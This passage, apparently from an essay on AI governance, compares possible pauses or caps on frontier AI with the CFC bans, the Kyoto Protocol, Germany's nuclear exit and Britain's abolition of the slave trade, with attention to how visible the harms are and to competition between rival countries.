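AI most resembles the case of the Kyoto Protocol in how visible its harms are. Sunstein thinks Americans gave up CFC sprays in the 1970s partly because they could easily imagine skin cancer, and partly because switching deodorants was no hardship. Most people know of an AI catastrophe, like the worst effects of climate change, only from predictions. The AI harms that moved voters in 2026 were electricity bills, water use and rents near data centres.

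A serious accident could change AI policy as Fukushima changed Germany's nuclear policy. The German government reversed course within days, even though the accident was on the other side of the world and killed nobody in Germany. A frightened public might also give up more than the danger justified, because if a limit on AI delayed a cure, the patients who died waiting would be as hard to identify as the victims of coal smoke.

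A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would be a temporary sacrifice, like the closures of 2020, while a permanent cap would be more like the nuclear exit. But during the pandemic governments could watch infections fall and vaccines arrive, and researchers have no comparable measure of when AI has become safe. Kyoto's first targets covered only five years, which did little to reassure the Senate because everyone understood that further cuts would follow. Opponents would judge an AI pause the same way if they expected governments to keep extending it.

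Limits on AI resemble the Kyoto Protocol and the abolition of the slave trade in that rivals could gain from one country's restraint. The US Senate objected to Kyoto because China and India would have no limits, and exempting China from an AI agreement would alarm Washington at least as much. Britain accepted large gains by its rivals when it gave up the slave trade. It even accepted some risk to its security, since its searches of foreign ships led to disputes with France and war scares with the United States and Spain. But Britain had the strongest navy in the world, and its competitors gained sugar business rather than military power.

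A country that gave up frontier AI alone might let a rival gain a military advantage, a risk that none of the four cases involved. Britain's experience is therefore weak evidence that the United States or China would stop first and wait for the other. The wait can also be long. In 1807 the British expected other countries to follow quickly, but Cuba did not enforce its ban on slave imports until 1867.
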